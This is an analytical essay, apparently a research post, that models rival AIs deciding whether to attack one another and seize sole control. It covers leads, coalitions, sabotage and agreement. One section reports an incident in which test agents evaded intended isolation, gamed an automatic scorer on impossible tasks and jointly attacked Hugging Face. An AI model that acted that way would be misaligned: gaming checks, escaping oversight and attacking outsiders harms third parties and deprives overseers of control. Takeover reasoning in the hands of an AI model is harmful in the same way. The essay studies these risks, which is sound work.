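The laggard also has to choose whether to defend itself. The draft argues that it should, even if it has little chance of finishing in time, but this assumes that defence takes almost no resources. Suppose survival is worth 100 to the laggard, a defence uses resources worth 5, and the leader will attack with probability 0.8. If the defence has a 10 per cent chance of being ready in time, it raises the laggard's chance of survival by 8 percentage points. That is worth 8, so the laggard should defend. If the chance is only 5 per cent, the defence is worth 4 and the laggard should spend its resources on something else. But even a slow attack succeeds against an undefended rival, so giving up on defence can make a likely defeat certain.

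In a further version, each AI may attack, defend or do neither. If the leader defends, the laggard's attack succeeds only if lag time plus attack time is less than defence time. With the 10-day attack, 5-day defence and 6-day lag used above, the attack would be ready on day 16, 11 days after the leader's defence. The laggard also needs the leader not to strike first. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein therefore think the laggard is unlikely to attack. They think the leader will usually prefer attacking to defending, because a failed attack leaves it about as well off as a successful defence. That comparison assumes that the surviving rival won't retaliate effectively against a leader that spent its time on attack.

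### Not knowing who is ahead

We have assumed so far that each AI knows whether it is the leader, but it may not. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models AI firms whose internal systems become visible to others only after a deployment lag. A firm that compares its own unreleased system with a rival's released one could easily think it is ahead when it is behind.

The draft represents this uncertainty by allowing the lag to be negative. An AI might be sure that six months separate it from its rival but see only a 50 per cent chance that it is ahead. It then gives equal probability to lags of plus and minus six months. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein say that this uncertainty makes attack less attractive because the attack is less likely to succeed, and because the AI is more likely to be attacked itself and so has more reason to defend.

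A small game with invented payoffs shows when this works. Two AIs each think they have an even chance of being the leader. Controlling everything is worth 1, coexisting is worth 1/2, and defeat or a failed attack is worth 0. In this game, a leader's attack beats a defending laggard with probability 0.92, a laggard's attack never beats a defending leader, and defending does not reduce an AI's payoff. The table gives one AI's expected utility.

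| | Rival defends | Rival attacks |
|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| **AI defends** | 0.50 | 0.27 |

If the AI attacks a defending rival, it wins only if it is ahead and its attack succeeds, which has probability 0.5 × 0.92 = 0.46. If both attack, whichever is ahead strikes first and wins. If the AI defends and its rival attacks, it survives if it is ahead, or if it is behind and its defence is ready in time, which has probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.08 = 0.54. Survival is worth 1/2.

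An AI that knew it was the leader would attack, because its 0.92 chance of success is more than 1/2. An AI that doesn't know whether it leads does better to defend if it expects its rival to defend, but to attack if it thinks the rival is more than about 15 per cent likely to attack. Uncertainty therefore makes peace possible, but only just, because a laggard's defence is rarely ready in time. If the leader's attack succeeds with probability 0.6 instead of 0.92, an uncertain AI should defend unless it thinks the chance of being attacked is above 57 per cent. Not knowing who leads therefore gives the most protection when defences often work, which is also when the case for expecting a singleton is weakest.

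### More than two AIs

To become a singleton by force, an AI has to defeat every rival. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein argue that this gets harder as the number of rivals grows, because the attacker must divide its resources among more attacks and each extra rival adds another condition it must meet. An AI with more rivals is also more likely to be attacked. If each rival has an independent 10 per cent chance of attacking, the risk of attack is 10 per cent with one rival and 61 per cent with nine. The draft assumes that one completed defence works against every rival, so defending becomes more valuable as rivals are added but takes no more resources.

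Extra rivals don't always make victory harder. Suppose two rivals trail the leader by 6 and 12 days, an attack takes 10 days to prepare, and a defence takes 5. Counting from the end of the leader's takeoff, the rivals will have their defences ready on days 11 and 17. If the leader can prepare both attacks at once, it strikes on day 10 and beats both. In that case, a leader that can beat the nearest rival can also beat every rival further behind, however many there are. If the leader has to prepare its attacks one after the other, it disables the nearest rival on day 10, but its second attack isn't ready until day 20, three days after the other rival's defence. The number of rivals matters when attacks compete for the same resources or when different rivals need different attacks.

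A simple calculation shows how much they can matter. The figures are illustrative arithmetic and do not come from the draft. There are n AIs, and one of them is deciding whether to attack all the others. Complete victory is worth 1, anything less is worth 0, and peace gives each AI an equal share, worth 1/n. The attacker beats each rival with probability p, independently of the rest. It has n − 1 rivals, so its chance of complete victory is p multiplied by itself n − 1 times, or p to the power n − 1. Since failure is worth 0 and victory 1, the threshold for attacking is simply the value of peace, and an attack pays if

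p^(n − 1) > 1/n.

| Number of AIs | Value of peace, 1/n | Chance of complete victory if p = 0.6 | Chance of complete victory if p = 0.92 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.500 | 0.600 | 0.920 |
| 3 | 0.333 | 0.360 | 0.846 |
| 4 | 0.250 | 0.216 | 0.779 |
| 10 | 0.100 | 0.010 | 0.472 |
| 47 | 0.0213 | less than 0.0001 | 0.0216 |
| 48 | 0.0208 | less than 0.0001 | 0.0199 |

If the chance p of beating any one rival is 0.6, an attack is worthwhile when there are two or three AIs but not when there are four or more. With p at 0.92, the value used in the draft's illustration, an attack stops being worthwhile only at 48 AIs, and with p at 0.99, only at 645. A modest increase in p raises this number greatly because the attacker has to beat every rival.

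Attacking can also be the better choice when it will probably fail. With p at 0.92, the chance of complete victory falls below one half once there are ten AIs, but attacking remains the better choice until there are 48. With 10 to 47 AIs, sole control is unlikely, but an AI of this kind would try for it anyway. With 47, it would accept a nearly 98 per cent chance of losing everything because its peaceful share is worth so little to it.

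This willingness to gamble comes from assuming that an AI's utility is proportional to the share it controls. An AI might instead value each further gain less than the last. If its utility is the square root of its share, a quarter of everything is worth half as much as the whole, and peace is worth 1/√n. With p at 0.92, an attack stops being worthwhile at 19 AIs, where the chance of victory is 0.223 and peace is worth 0.229. With p at 0.6, an attack is never worthwhile, even against a single rival, because 0.6 is less than 1/√2, or about 0.71.

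Treating every failure as worth 0 also has a large effect. Suppose there are four AIs, p is 0.6 and utility is again proportional to the share held. The attacker disables whichever rivals it can, nobody retaliates, and the attacker shares everything equally with the survivors. Its expected share is 0.544, more than double the 0.25 it would get from peace. The draft mentions such partial victories in a footnote but doesn't model them. In the calculation above, four AIs deter an attack only because an attacker that disables just some of its rivals gets nothing. In practice, the survivors would have to be able and willing to punish it.

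### One weakness or many

The calculations for n AIs also assumed that the attacker's success against one rival was independent of its success against another. If all the rivals run on software with the same flaw, one attack might disable them all. The chance of complete victory is then p, however many rivals there are.

If rivals share a weakness and utility is proportional to the share held, an AI with p at 0.6 or 0.92 does better by attacking, however many rivals it has. Adding rivals can also make attacking the better choice. An AI with a 40 per cent chance of success should leave a single rival alone, since peace is worth 1/2. With three AIs, peace is worth only 1/3, so the same AI should attack. The AI with square-root utility and p at 0.6, which would never attack rivals with independent weaknesses, should also attack once there are three AIs.

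Even a small chance of a shared weakness matters. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that one attack will work or fail against all the rivals together, and a 90 per cent chance that each attack succeeds or fails independently. With p at 0.6 and proportional utility, the chance of complete victory is

0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.6^(n − 1).

This never falls below 0.06, however many AIs there are. An attack is worthwhile when there are up to four AIs, isn't worthwhile when there are 5 to 16, and is worthwhile again from 17 on, where an equal share is worth less than 0.06. Adding an AI therefore makes peace safer in a group of four but less safe in a group of 16.

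No fixed number of rivals makes the singleton assumption unsound. One rival can be enough if defences are quick or the leader has little to gain from controlling everything, but even a thousand may not be enough if they all have the same flaw.

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein recommend making AIs more varied so that an attacker needs longer to prepare against all of them. They acknowledge that if AIs differ a lot, the same method may not align them all with human interests. In a talk announced as *A Thousand AI Constitutions*, Goldstein proposed training many AIs on different value systems, partly to avoid a single failure that affects them all. But AIs with different values could share a security flaw if they run on the same chips and software.

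The draft's case for preferring several AIs also depends on independence. In its example, each new AI has a 10 per cent chance of being aligned. A singleton would therefore have a 10 per cent chance of being on humanity's side, while a large population would almost certainly include some aligned AIs, about a tenth of the total. But if developers train all their AIs in the same way, the AIs may nearly all be aligned or nearly all misaligned, which would still leave roughly a 90 per cent chance that humanity had hardly any allies among them.

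### Testing the assumptions

The Lag-Attack-Defense model has only one round, and if the leader fails to win it, the outcome is multipolar. *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* (2023) allows for a multipolar situation that later becomes a singleton because the balance of power changes. A 2 per cent chance each year that some AI takes sole control, for example, adds up to a 64 per cent chance over 50 years. A group of rivals large enough to prevent a takeover now may therefore not prevent one permanently.

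Later rounds can also protect a laggard, because they give it a chance to punish a failed attack or catch up. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* cites economic models of research races in which firms observe and respond to one another's progress. In some cases a firm that is behind leaps ahead, and in others it gets discouraged and makes less effort. The single-round model leaves out both possibilities.

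The model is also deterministic, so once the times are fixed, an attack is certain either to succeed or to fail. Whether it is ready an hour before the defence or an hour after can decide whether the leader gets everything or nothing. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein suggest replacing this rule with a contest formula of the kind described earlier, with computing power as the input. If the leader uses twice as much computing power as the laggard, it wins with probability 2/3 in the standard version, and 8/9 if each side's computing power is cubed. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) also allows for partial victory. In its model, a large enough lead makes a breakout decisive, but each side can keep a share of control if the outcome is contested.

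Once relative capability affects the odds of winning, the speed and shape of takeoff matter again. Bostrom describes two projects six months apart. Each takes nine months to get from human-level AI to AI that drives most of its own improvement, and three more months to reach strong superintelligence. The leader reaches strong superintelligence after 12 months, three months before the follower's AI starts driving most of its own improvement. The leader's rapid growth could make its victory almost certain in a model where greater capability raises the odds, but in the deterministic model it makes no difference unless it changes how long attack or defence takes.

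The assumption of equal takeoff times is easier to drop, because each AI can have its own takeoff time. The leader then wins if its takeoff time plus its attack time is less than the lag plus the laggard's takeoff and defence times. If both takeoffs last 30 days, an attack takes 10, a defence takes 5 and the lag is 6, the leader strikes on day 40, a day before the laggard would be safe. If the laggard's takeoff lasts only 25 days, it is safe on day 36, before the leader can strike. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein mention that aligned AIs might be slightly less capable than unaligned ones because alignment constrains them further. A developer that starts first but takes longer over safety could lose its lead this way.

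The model also assumes that each AI chooses without knowing the other's choice. If the laggard can see an attack coming, it will probably defend, so the leader can't count on finding it undefended.

Finally, the AIs in the model can't bargain. The draft's main justification is that a leader could accept concessions from a laggard and attack it anyway. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein finds similar commitment problems between AIs and people. If AIs can make agreements that hold, peace may be worth more than a share of what already exists. Suppose trade raises the total value by half, so that each AI gets 1.5/n from peace. In the example with independent weaknesses and proportional utility, an attack with p at 0.92 then stops being worthwhile at 41 AIs instead of 48. With p at 0.6, an attack is no longer worthwhile even against one rival, since peace between two AIs is worth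 0.75 to each.

In their draft, Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein suggest limiting what each AI knows about its opponents, so that a would-be attacker is less confident of winning. They note that political scientists often recommend the opposite, because parties that know each other's strength can more easily agree on terms that both prefer to fighting. Hiding capabilities may therefore prevent an attack if the AIs cannot make binding agreements, but may cause one if they can.

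## How many separate rivals there are: leads, copies and coalitions

The calculations so far took the number of AIs, n, as given. Counting real rivals is harder, because an AI may be too far behind to matter, and a million copies of one model may behave like a single AI. Two AIs built by different companies may also join forces against a third.

### When a lead becomes decisive

A lead of a few months gives a bigger advantage when progress is faster. In Bostrom's example of two projects six months apart, the follower is still six months behind when the leader reaches strong superintelligence, but those six months now include the period of fastest progress.

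If capability doubles every T months, an AI that is L months ahead of its nearest competitor is 2^(L/T) times as capable. A six-month lead makes it 2 times as capable if the doubling time is six months, 64 times if it is one month and 4,096 times if it is half a month. A lead is therefore overwhelming only if it is much longer than the doubling time.

If capability doubles steadily, this factor stays the same, however fast the doubling is. It grows only if greater capability speeds up progress more than proportionally. Suppose a project's capability, C, grows at a rate of C^r per year, where r measures how strongly capability feeds back into progress. Each project starts at C = 1, and the leader starts six months before the follower. The table gives the leader's capability divided by the follower's.

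| Feedback, r | When the follower begins | 4.8 months later | 5.9 months later |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 1.56 | 1.46 | 1.44 |
| 1 | 1.65 | 1.65 | 1.65 |
| 2 | 2 | 6 | 61 |

If r is 1/2, the follower slowly closes the gap in relative terms. If r is 2, the leader's capability approaches infinity as its first year ends, by which time the follower's has only doubled. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a report mostly by researchers at Google DeepMind, calls this hyperbolic growth and notes that in finite natural systems, frictions typically slow it long before that point. Even AIs doing research at superhuman speed would have to wait for experiments to finish, and they would need reliable ways to tell whether a new system was better than the old one. Genewein and colleagues think that self-improvement might fizzle out fairly quickly or become explosive, and that nobody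 yet understands the process well enough to say which.

### How long current leads are

Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines many test results into a single measure of model capability, the Epoch Capabilities Index. According to its *The Epoch Brief* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-4 led this index for roughly a year after its release in March 2023. No later model has led for as long. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the lead changed hands 17 times between February 2024 and the middle of 2026, and that the median model led for about seven weeks. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 more recently overtook Google's Gemini 4 Carbon to lead a different index.

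The median model holds the lead for seven weeks, but a company can stay in front for longer by replacing its own leading model. In Epoch AI's list of record-setting reasoning models, for example, OpenAI's o3-pro comes directly after o3. Some changes of lead may also be measurement error. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 144.6 and o3, released about two weeks later, scored 147.1, but the 90 per cent confidence intervals for the two scores overlap.

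Researchers have more often measured the lag of open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. These are seldom the leader's closest competitors, but they affect how many other people could run a capable AI. Jack Edwards and Luke Emberson calculated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, or 8 index points, since January. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists this result and a lag of about seven months on a test of reasoning about furniture assembly. The conversion from points to months is also uncertain. The frontier has risen by an average of 14 points a year since September 2024, and at that pace 8 points would take about seven months rather than four.

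Open models tend to lag further behind on harder tests. Britain's AI Security Institute found that they were about four months behind on separate cybersecurity tasks and about seven months behind on simulated attacks against whole networks, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. The Institute considers the seven-month result weaker evidence because it comes from fewer tests. *How far behind are open models*, a post on LessWrong, compares public benchmarks with private ones and concludes that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. The post adds that private tests may overstate the gap if testers run open models through outside hosting companies that make them perform worse.

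Comparisons between countries disagree in a similar way. Transformer's *The many contradictions of Jensen Huang* puts the American lead over China at about seven months and attributes it to having roughly ten times as much computing power. Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero, Stanford report shows* quotes Stanford's 2026 AI Index, which found that the gap had "effectively closed" because the top American model led by only 2.7 per cent in March. Both could be right, since a small difference in scores can take months to close if scores are rising slowly.

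To compare a lead with a doubling time, we need both from the same measure. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* gives both from a report by Mozilla, the nonprofit behind Firefox. Mozilla used data from METR, a research nonprofit that measures the length of the tasks, in human working time, that a model can complete with a 50% success rate. Mozilla estimated that closed models are 4.4 months ahead of open-weight ones and that the closed models' task length doubles every 5.5 months. The closed models can therefore handle tasks about 2^(4.4/5.5) = 1.7 times as long. If the true gap is twice as large, the factor is about 3.

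Suppose task length, though not a measure of power, were the input to the standard contest described earlier, in which the odds depend on the ratio between the two sides. A factor of 1.7 would give the leader a 64 per cent chance of winning, and a factor of 3 would give it 75 per cent. A 4.4-month lead would give a factor of 1,000 only if the doubling time fell from five and a half months to about two weeks.

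Mozilla also estimated that the length of task open models can complete doubles every 3.9 months, so if both trends continued, open models would catch up in about 11 months. One reason to doubt this projection is that Mozilla campaigns for open models. Another is that a developer can catch up partly by training its model on a stronger model's outputs, which helps much less once there is no stronger model to learn from.

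### Leads that benchmarks miss

These comparisons mostly cover models that the public can use. A company may have something better that it hasn't released, so its internal lead is

public lead + its own release delay − its rival's release delay.

Suppose public rankings put company A's released model one month ahead of company B's. If A holds its models back for five months before releasing them and B for two, A is really four months ahead. If the delays are swapped, A is two months behind.

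Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that in the AI Security Institute's spring 2026 tests, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 appeared only slightly worse than Anthropic's unreleased Mythos model at carrying out a cyberattack. A version of GPT-5.5 was available to the public, so in this case the withheld model had little advantage. The article also reports that DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, estimated that its V4 model was three to six months behind the frontier, but DeepSeek could compare V4 only with the models it knew about.

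A short lead may be long enough for a successful attack. In the Lag-Attack-Defense model, a seven-week lead is decisive if an attack takes six weeks, but may not be if an attack takes a year.

### When copies count as one agent

Suppose a company runs a million copies of one model. Whether other AIs face one rival or a million depends on whether the copies have the same goals, share what they know and act together.

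AIs that run identical software can still have different goals. Two copies of the pi-computing AI want the same thing if each values digits regardless of which machine computes them. But if each values only the digits its own hardware computes, they are rivals for every spare processor.

Copies with the same goals may still fail to act together. Suppose two copies that value all digits equally can each claim one of two free computing sites. A single message could let them choose different sites. If they can't communicate and each picks at random, they will pick the same site half the time and get an average of 1.5 sites between them instead of 2. If they can't communicate, are deterministic and receive identical inputs, they will always pick the same site and get only one.

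Kaj Sotala, writing as xuenay (2016), argues that there may be no sharp line between many collaborating AIs and one AI with many parts. If AIs share information so completely that several can process the same data at once, they may differ from a single AI only in degree. He thinks it makes more sense to call them separate if each has developed its own concepts and has to translate whatever it learns from the others.

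Genewein and colleagues also allow that one superintelligence might consist of millions of instances acting in parallel. They draw on the philosophical idea of a group agent, such as a corporation, which may have beliefs and aims that differ from those of its members. A fully automated company could be a group agent. Their extreme example of a group with shared goals is copies of a single AI, which could also exchange information much faster than people can. An AI running a large organisation might communicate directly with every worker, without the layers of managers a human would need.

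A group of closely coordinated copies isn't necessarily more capable than a more varied group. Human organisations benefit from specialists who know different things. Genewein and colleagues consider it an open question how far copies of one language model can get the same benefit from being given different instructions. They also want research into protecting groups of agents from members that mislead the rest. A group that pools all its information is easier to treat as one agent, but one corrupted member may be able to mislead the whole group.

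Copies can count as one target even when they don't act as one agent, because they may all have the same security flaw. An attacker facing a million copies that don't cooperate with each other would then have to bargain with each one separately, but could break into all of them the same way.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined the incident for METR, at OpenAI's invitation, in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them isolated from one another. About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of these agents took part in the attack.

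The agents had different tasks, but many shared an objective. OpenAI had unintentionally given them impossible tasks, which they could pass only by deceiving the automatic scorer, so a general method of deceiving it would help them all. They shared information through messages and divided up the work. One agent gave out hundreds of assignments, about a tenth of the total during the periods when it was active. Agents that received assignments often passed parts of them on to others. In a random sample of 30 agents, Wijk and colleagues found that 9 had at some point received work that originated with this coordinator. The agents also developed conventions for claiming, vetoing and stopping work.

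Some agents risked failing their own tasks to get information for the group. In Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026), Andrew Hall, a researcher at Anthropic, describes this preference for collective efforts over individual goals as one of the most striking findings. We would expect similar behaviour from the parts of a single agent. But some of the agents that took these risks believed they had already done something that would disqualify them. An agent that expects to fail anyway gives up very little by helping others, so its behaviour is weaker evidence that it put the group first.

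The 1,200 agents did not behave entirely like a single agent. About 500 of them did not join the attack, though some may have stopped running before they had the chance. Mother Jones describes an agent that reasoned that it should obey the collective, tried to delay, and then apparently let others convince it to run an experiment that would make it fail. If it needed persuading, it still had some goals or judgements of its own.

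The group's membership also didn't match the boundaries between models. Agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol worked with agents running on an unreleased OpenAI model, while most of the agents OpenAI had launched never took part in the exchange. There were tens of thousands of agents running on at least two models, but for a few days the group that mattered most to Hugging Face was a mixture of about 700 of them.

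Wijk and colleagues could not read everything themselves, so they relied heavily on AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. Their data also left out a small fraction of the activity. The incident is still good evidence that agents can organise themselves on a large scale when one solution would help nearly all of them. It is much weaker evidence about what they would do when helping one agent means another must fail, as is usual between rivals.

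### Power shares and coalitions

The number of separate agents matters less than which of them could win together. Suppose three AIs hold 45, 45 and 10 per cent of all power, and any group with more than half can take control. No AI has a majority alone, but any two together do. The AI with 10 per cent is therefore just as useful to a partner as either of the others.

The Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953, expresses this as a number. In this example, an AI's value is the fraction of the possible orders of joining a coalition in which its arrival gives the coalition a majority. Three AIs can join in six orders. With shares of 45, 45 and 10, the second to join always completes the majority. Each AI is second in two of the six orders, so each has a value of 1/3.

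Now suppose the shares are 51, 39 and 10. The first AI has a majority on its own, so it completes the majority in every order. Its value is 1, and the others' values are 0.

A common measure of concentration, the effective number of rivals, does not capture this difference. It is 1 divided by the sum of the squared shares, which equals n when n AIs have equal shares.

| Power shares of A, B and C | Shapley values | Effective number |
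|---|---|---|
| 45, 45, 10 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 1/(0.45² + 0.45² + 0.10²) = 2.41 |
| 51, 39, 10 | 1, 0, 0 | 1/(0.51² + 0.39² + 0.10²) = 2.37 |

The effective number is about 2.4 in both cases, but in the second case no rival can stop A. Only 6 per cent of total power has to move from B to A to turn the first case into the second. If power depends mainly on computing hardware, A might do this by taking over some of B's data centres and running more copies of itself.

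The result also depends on how much power it takes to win. If defence is strong, control might require two thirds of all power. A and B would then need each other in both cases, because neither could reach the threshold with only C's help. The Shapley values are 1/2, 1/2 and 0 for both sets of shares, so stronger defences protect B from an AI with 51 per cent but leave C with no influence.

Coalitions can also stop a leader that would beat each of its rivals separately. Suppose one AI holds 40 per cent of power, three others hold 20 per cent each, and control again takes more than half. The largest AI completes the majority whenever it is second or third to join, so its value is 1/2. Each smaller AI has a value of 1/6. If the three smaller AIs combine permanently, they hold 60 per cent, and the largest AI's value falls to 0. The largest AI might have been safer with 35 per cent if that had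 made the others less inclined to unite.

These Shapley values assume that power adds up and that every order of joining is equally likely. AIs with incompatible systems might be weaker together than the sum of their shares, and some might never cooperate because their goals conflict too much. In those cases, the values would overstate what the smaller AIs could gain from an alliance.

### AIs that merge

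An alliance may also be unstable. Suppose A, B and C have shares of 45, 45 and 10, and A and B agree to take control and split everything equally. C can offer A 60 per cent to change sides and keep 40 for itself. B can then offer C half, which leaves both of them better off. No division is stable, because whenever an AI has a positive share, the other two can exclude it and divide that share between themselves.

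If A and B merge into one AI, neither can leave, and the process stops. One ending of *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025 by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, includes such a merger. The leading American AI and its Chinese rival design a successor to replace them both. The two governments expect it to serve both countries, but it pursues a mixture of the two AIs' own goals. This leaves a single dominant AI, although neither original AI defeated the other.

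Before the merger, a third AI with 10 per cent of power could partner with either side. Afterwards it would have no influence, although its share of power hadn't changed. It would therefore have a strong reason to prevent the merger or join it early. An observer who counted three AIs before the merger and concluded that a singleton was unlikely would be wrong, because the merger would create one by agreement.

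The number of AIs can also differ from the number of people or states that control them. *Outcomes of the Geopolitical Singularity*, a forum post about how nations might handle advanced AI, defines a multipolar outcome as one in which no nation has a decisive strategic advantage. One of its examples is a joint project in which the nuclear powers build a single superintelligence that serves all their governments. That superintelligence could still be a singleton by Bostrom's definition.

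The post puts the chance of one nation dominating at 17 per cent, of a multipolar outcome at 25 per cent and of an existential catastrophe at 58 per cent. The 17 per cent is a 2/3 chance that the leading project tries for dominance multiplied by a 1/4 chance that the attempt doesn't end in catastrophe. These are one person's guesses, and the multipolar figure includes worlds with one AI as well as worlds with many.

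### Rivals that sabotage the leader

Rivals can stop a leader without combining their power if they can damage its AI project. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes a form of deterrence it calls Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If one state makes an aggressive bid for sole dominance through AI, its rivals sabotage the project, by means ranging from covert cyberattacks to strikes on data centres. The paper argues that sabotage is relatively easy and that the leading AI powers already deter each other in this way.

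The earlier example shows why even limited sabotage could be worthwhile. Suppose A, B and C hold 51, 39 and 10 units of power. If B destroys 3 of A's units, A has 48, while B and C have 49 between them. No AI now has a majority alone, but any two have one together, so the Shapley values go from 1, 0 and 0 to 1/3 each. B has removed two thirds of A's influence by destroying about 6 per cent of its power. A would know this in advance, so it might prefer to stay below half to avoid provoking an attack.

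More rivals don't necessarily make this threat more reliable. Suppose that stopping A is worth 30 to each rival, that any one of them can do it, and that whoever does it loses 10 because A retaliates. A single rival would act, but if there are several, each would rather leave it to another. In the equilibrium where they all behave alike, each is indifferent between acting and waiting, so the chance that none of the others acts must be 10/30, or a third. The chance that nobody acts is then 11 per cent with two rivals, 19 per cent with three and 30 per cent with ten. The rivals could avoid this problem by agreeing that the second most powerful AI should always act.

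They also have to notice the bid in time, and an unreleased model may leave them little evidence of it. *Outcomes of the Geopolitical Singularity* describes a state whose rivals discover its secret project just before it gains a decisive advantage. The state offers small concessions, the rivals hold back because they underestimate the danger, and the state uses the extra months to finish. If capability were doubling every month, a three-month delay would let the project become eight times as capable.

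Deterrence may work differently between AIs than between states. A strike on a data centre can set back a project that is still training its model, but Genewein and colleagues point out that people or AIs can copy a finished AI exactly, including its memory, and restore it from a backup. An AI with copies in a hundred places would lose little if a rival destroyed one. Sabotage is therefore easiest before the leading AI has spread, when its rivals may still be unsure whether it is a threat.

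## How much weight an AI should give its own opinions

Rivals deciding whether to sabotage a leading AI may disagree about how dangerous it is. Suppose one AI thinks the leader is about to attack and four others think it is harmless. The alarmed AI might be wrong because the others have evidence that it lacks. It should also consider that if any of the five can launch the sabotage alone, the decision falls to whichever is most alarmed, and that AI is likely to have overestimated the danger.

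Evidence held by other AIs affects what an AI should believe. Their ability to act alone affects how sure it should be before it acts, even if it never learns what they think. Neither is a reason to change its goals, just as meeting a competitor gave the pi-computing AI no reason to care less about pi. AIs might agree to weight each one's goals by how well it predicts events, but that would be a term of their bargain rather than a change in the goals themselves.

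### Weighing estimates by their accuracy

Suppose several AIs estimate the number of months until the leader could attack. Each estimate equals the true number plus a random error that averages zero. The variance of the error is the average of its square, so a less accurate AI has a larger variance. If the errors are independent, the most accurate combined estimate weights each AI's estimate in proportion to its precision, which is 1 divided by the variance.

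Let an AI's own error variance be 1 and each peer's be 4. Its own precision is then 1 and each peer's is 1/4, so beside n peers its own estimate should get the weight

1/(1 + n/4) = 4/(4 + n).

The AI's own estimate gets a weight of 0.8 with one peer, 0.5 with four and 0.2 with sixteen. If its estimate is 10 months and four peers average 20, the best combined estimate is 15. Each peer is less reliable than the AI, so the AI still gives its own opinion four times as much weight as any single peer's. It defers to the group because there are many peers. The error variance of the combined estimate is 0.8 with one peer and 0.5 with four.

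An AI can estimate these variances from past predictions, but it may overrate itself. Suppose it and its four peers each have an error variance of 4, but it believes its own is 1. It then gives its own estimate a weight of 0.5 instead of 0.2, which raises the combined estimate's error variance from 0.8 to 1.25. Ignoring its peers would leave the variance at 4, so even an AI that greatly overrates itself gains a lot by using their estimates.

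### When rational agents must agree

In 1976 the game theorist Robert Aumann proved that two agents must have the same opinion about the probability of an event, and so cannot "agree to disagree", if three conditions hold. Both must update their beliefs by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence. They must have a common prior, which means they would assign the same probabilities if neither had any private evidence. And their current opinions about the event must be common knowledge, which means each knows the other's opinion, each knows that the other knows, and so on without end.

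Suppose two AIs, A and B, each start with a 50 per cent probability that a new reactor design works. Each runs its own test, which is right 80 per cent of the time. A's test is positive, so A raises its probability to 80 per cent. B's test is negative, so B lowers its probability to 20 per cent. When they tell each other these probabilities, each can work out the other's result. The results cancel out, and both AIs return to 50 per cent.

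If both tests had been positive, each AI would have announced 80 per cent and then risen to 0.64/(0.64 + 0.04), or about 94 per cent. Averaging would have left them at 80. An AI should use the evidence behind another's opinion, which can leave both more confident than either was at first.

Two AIs can agree without having used all their evidence. Suppose each sees a different one of two tossed coins, and both are asked whether the coins match. Each says the probability is 50 per cent, as the other expected, so they agree but learn nothing from each other's answer. If they had shared what they saw instead of their estimates, they would have known whether the coins matched.

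An AI has less reason to defer to another when their priors differ. Suppose A starts out thinking a reactor design has a 50 per cent chance of working, and B starts at 10 per cent. Both then see the same evidence, which is four times as likely if the design works as if it doesn't. A ends at 80 per cent and B at about 31. They have no more evidence to share, so they can keep disagreeing even though each knows the other's opinion perfectly. A has a reason to move towards B only if it thinks B's prior reflects something about reactors that its own prior missed. AIs from different developers, trained on different data, may well have different priors.

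A rival AI may also misreport a result for its own gain. Suppose B would gain if A abandoned the reactor. A thinks there is an even chance that B is honest, and that otherwise B will say the test was negative whatever it showed. If A starts at 50 per cent and has no test of its own, a negative report from B should lower its estimate only to 40 per cent, instead of the 20 per cent that would be right if A knew B was honest. A positive report should still raise the estimate to 80 per cent, because it goes against B's interest and only an honest B would make it.

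### What agreement costs

Agents without a common prior might still be able to talk their way to agreement. The computer scientist Aran Nayebi works out how much communication this could take. Nayebi (2026), in *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, considers N agents, some human and some AI, who must agree about M objectives. They agree when every pair's expected scores on each objective are within a small margin ε (epsilon) of each other, with high probability. He proves that there are cases in which no method of communicating can succeed with fewer bits than some constant times

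M × N² × log(1/ε).

The work required therefore grows in proportion to the number of objectives and to the square of the number of agents. Going from two agents and one objective to ten agents and five objectives multiplies it by 5 × 25 = 125. Increasing precision by narrowing the margin from 0.1 to 0.01 only doubles it.

This bound applies even to perfectly rational agents with unlimited computing power. Nayebi also shows that such agents can always reach agreement, and he gives an upper bound on the number of messages they need. One term in that upper bound grows with the seventh power of the number of agents, N, so doubling N multiplies that term by 128. The number of messages needed in the worst case lies somewhere between the two bounds.

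His guarantee is far weaker for agents with limited computing power. In one example, two agents share a prior, discuss one objective and accept a very loose margin, but must behave almost indistinguishably from ideal Bayesians. They are guaranteed to agree only within a number of steps that has about 19 trillion digits. This is an upper limit for one procedure, so it doesn't show that agreement has to take that long. But he proves that such procedures can need exponentially many samples when the agents' priors differ over something very rare.

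The first bound may matter less to AIs than to people. If the constant were 1, a thousand agents agreeing on a hundred objectives to within 0.001 would have to exchange about a billion bits, or 125 megabytes, a trivial amount for computers. A reader of *From barriers to alignment to the first formal corrigibility*, Nayebi's summary on LessWrong, made the related objection that some bits take much less effort to communicate than others, and that a large model already trains on more bits than it can store. Nayebi recommends seeking agreement on a small number of objectives. That is sensible for rival AIs too, especially since, as he notes, strategic misreporting can only make agreement harder.

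### When any one agent can act

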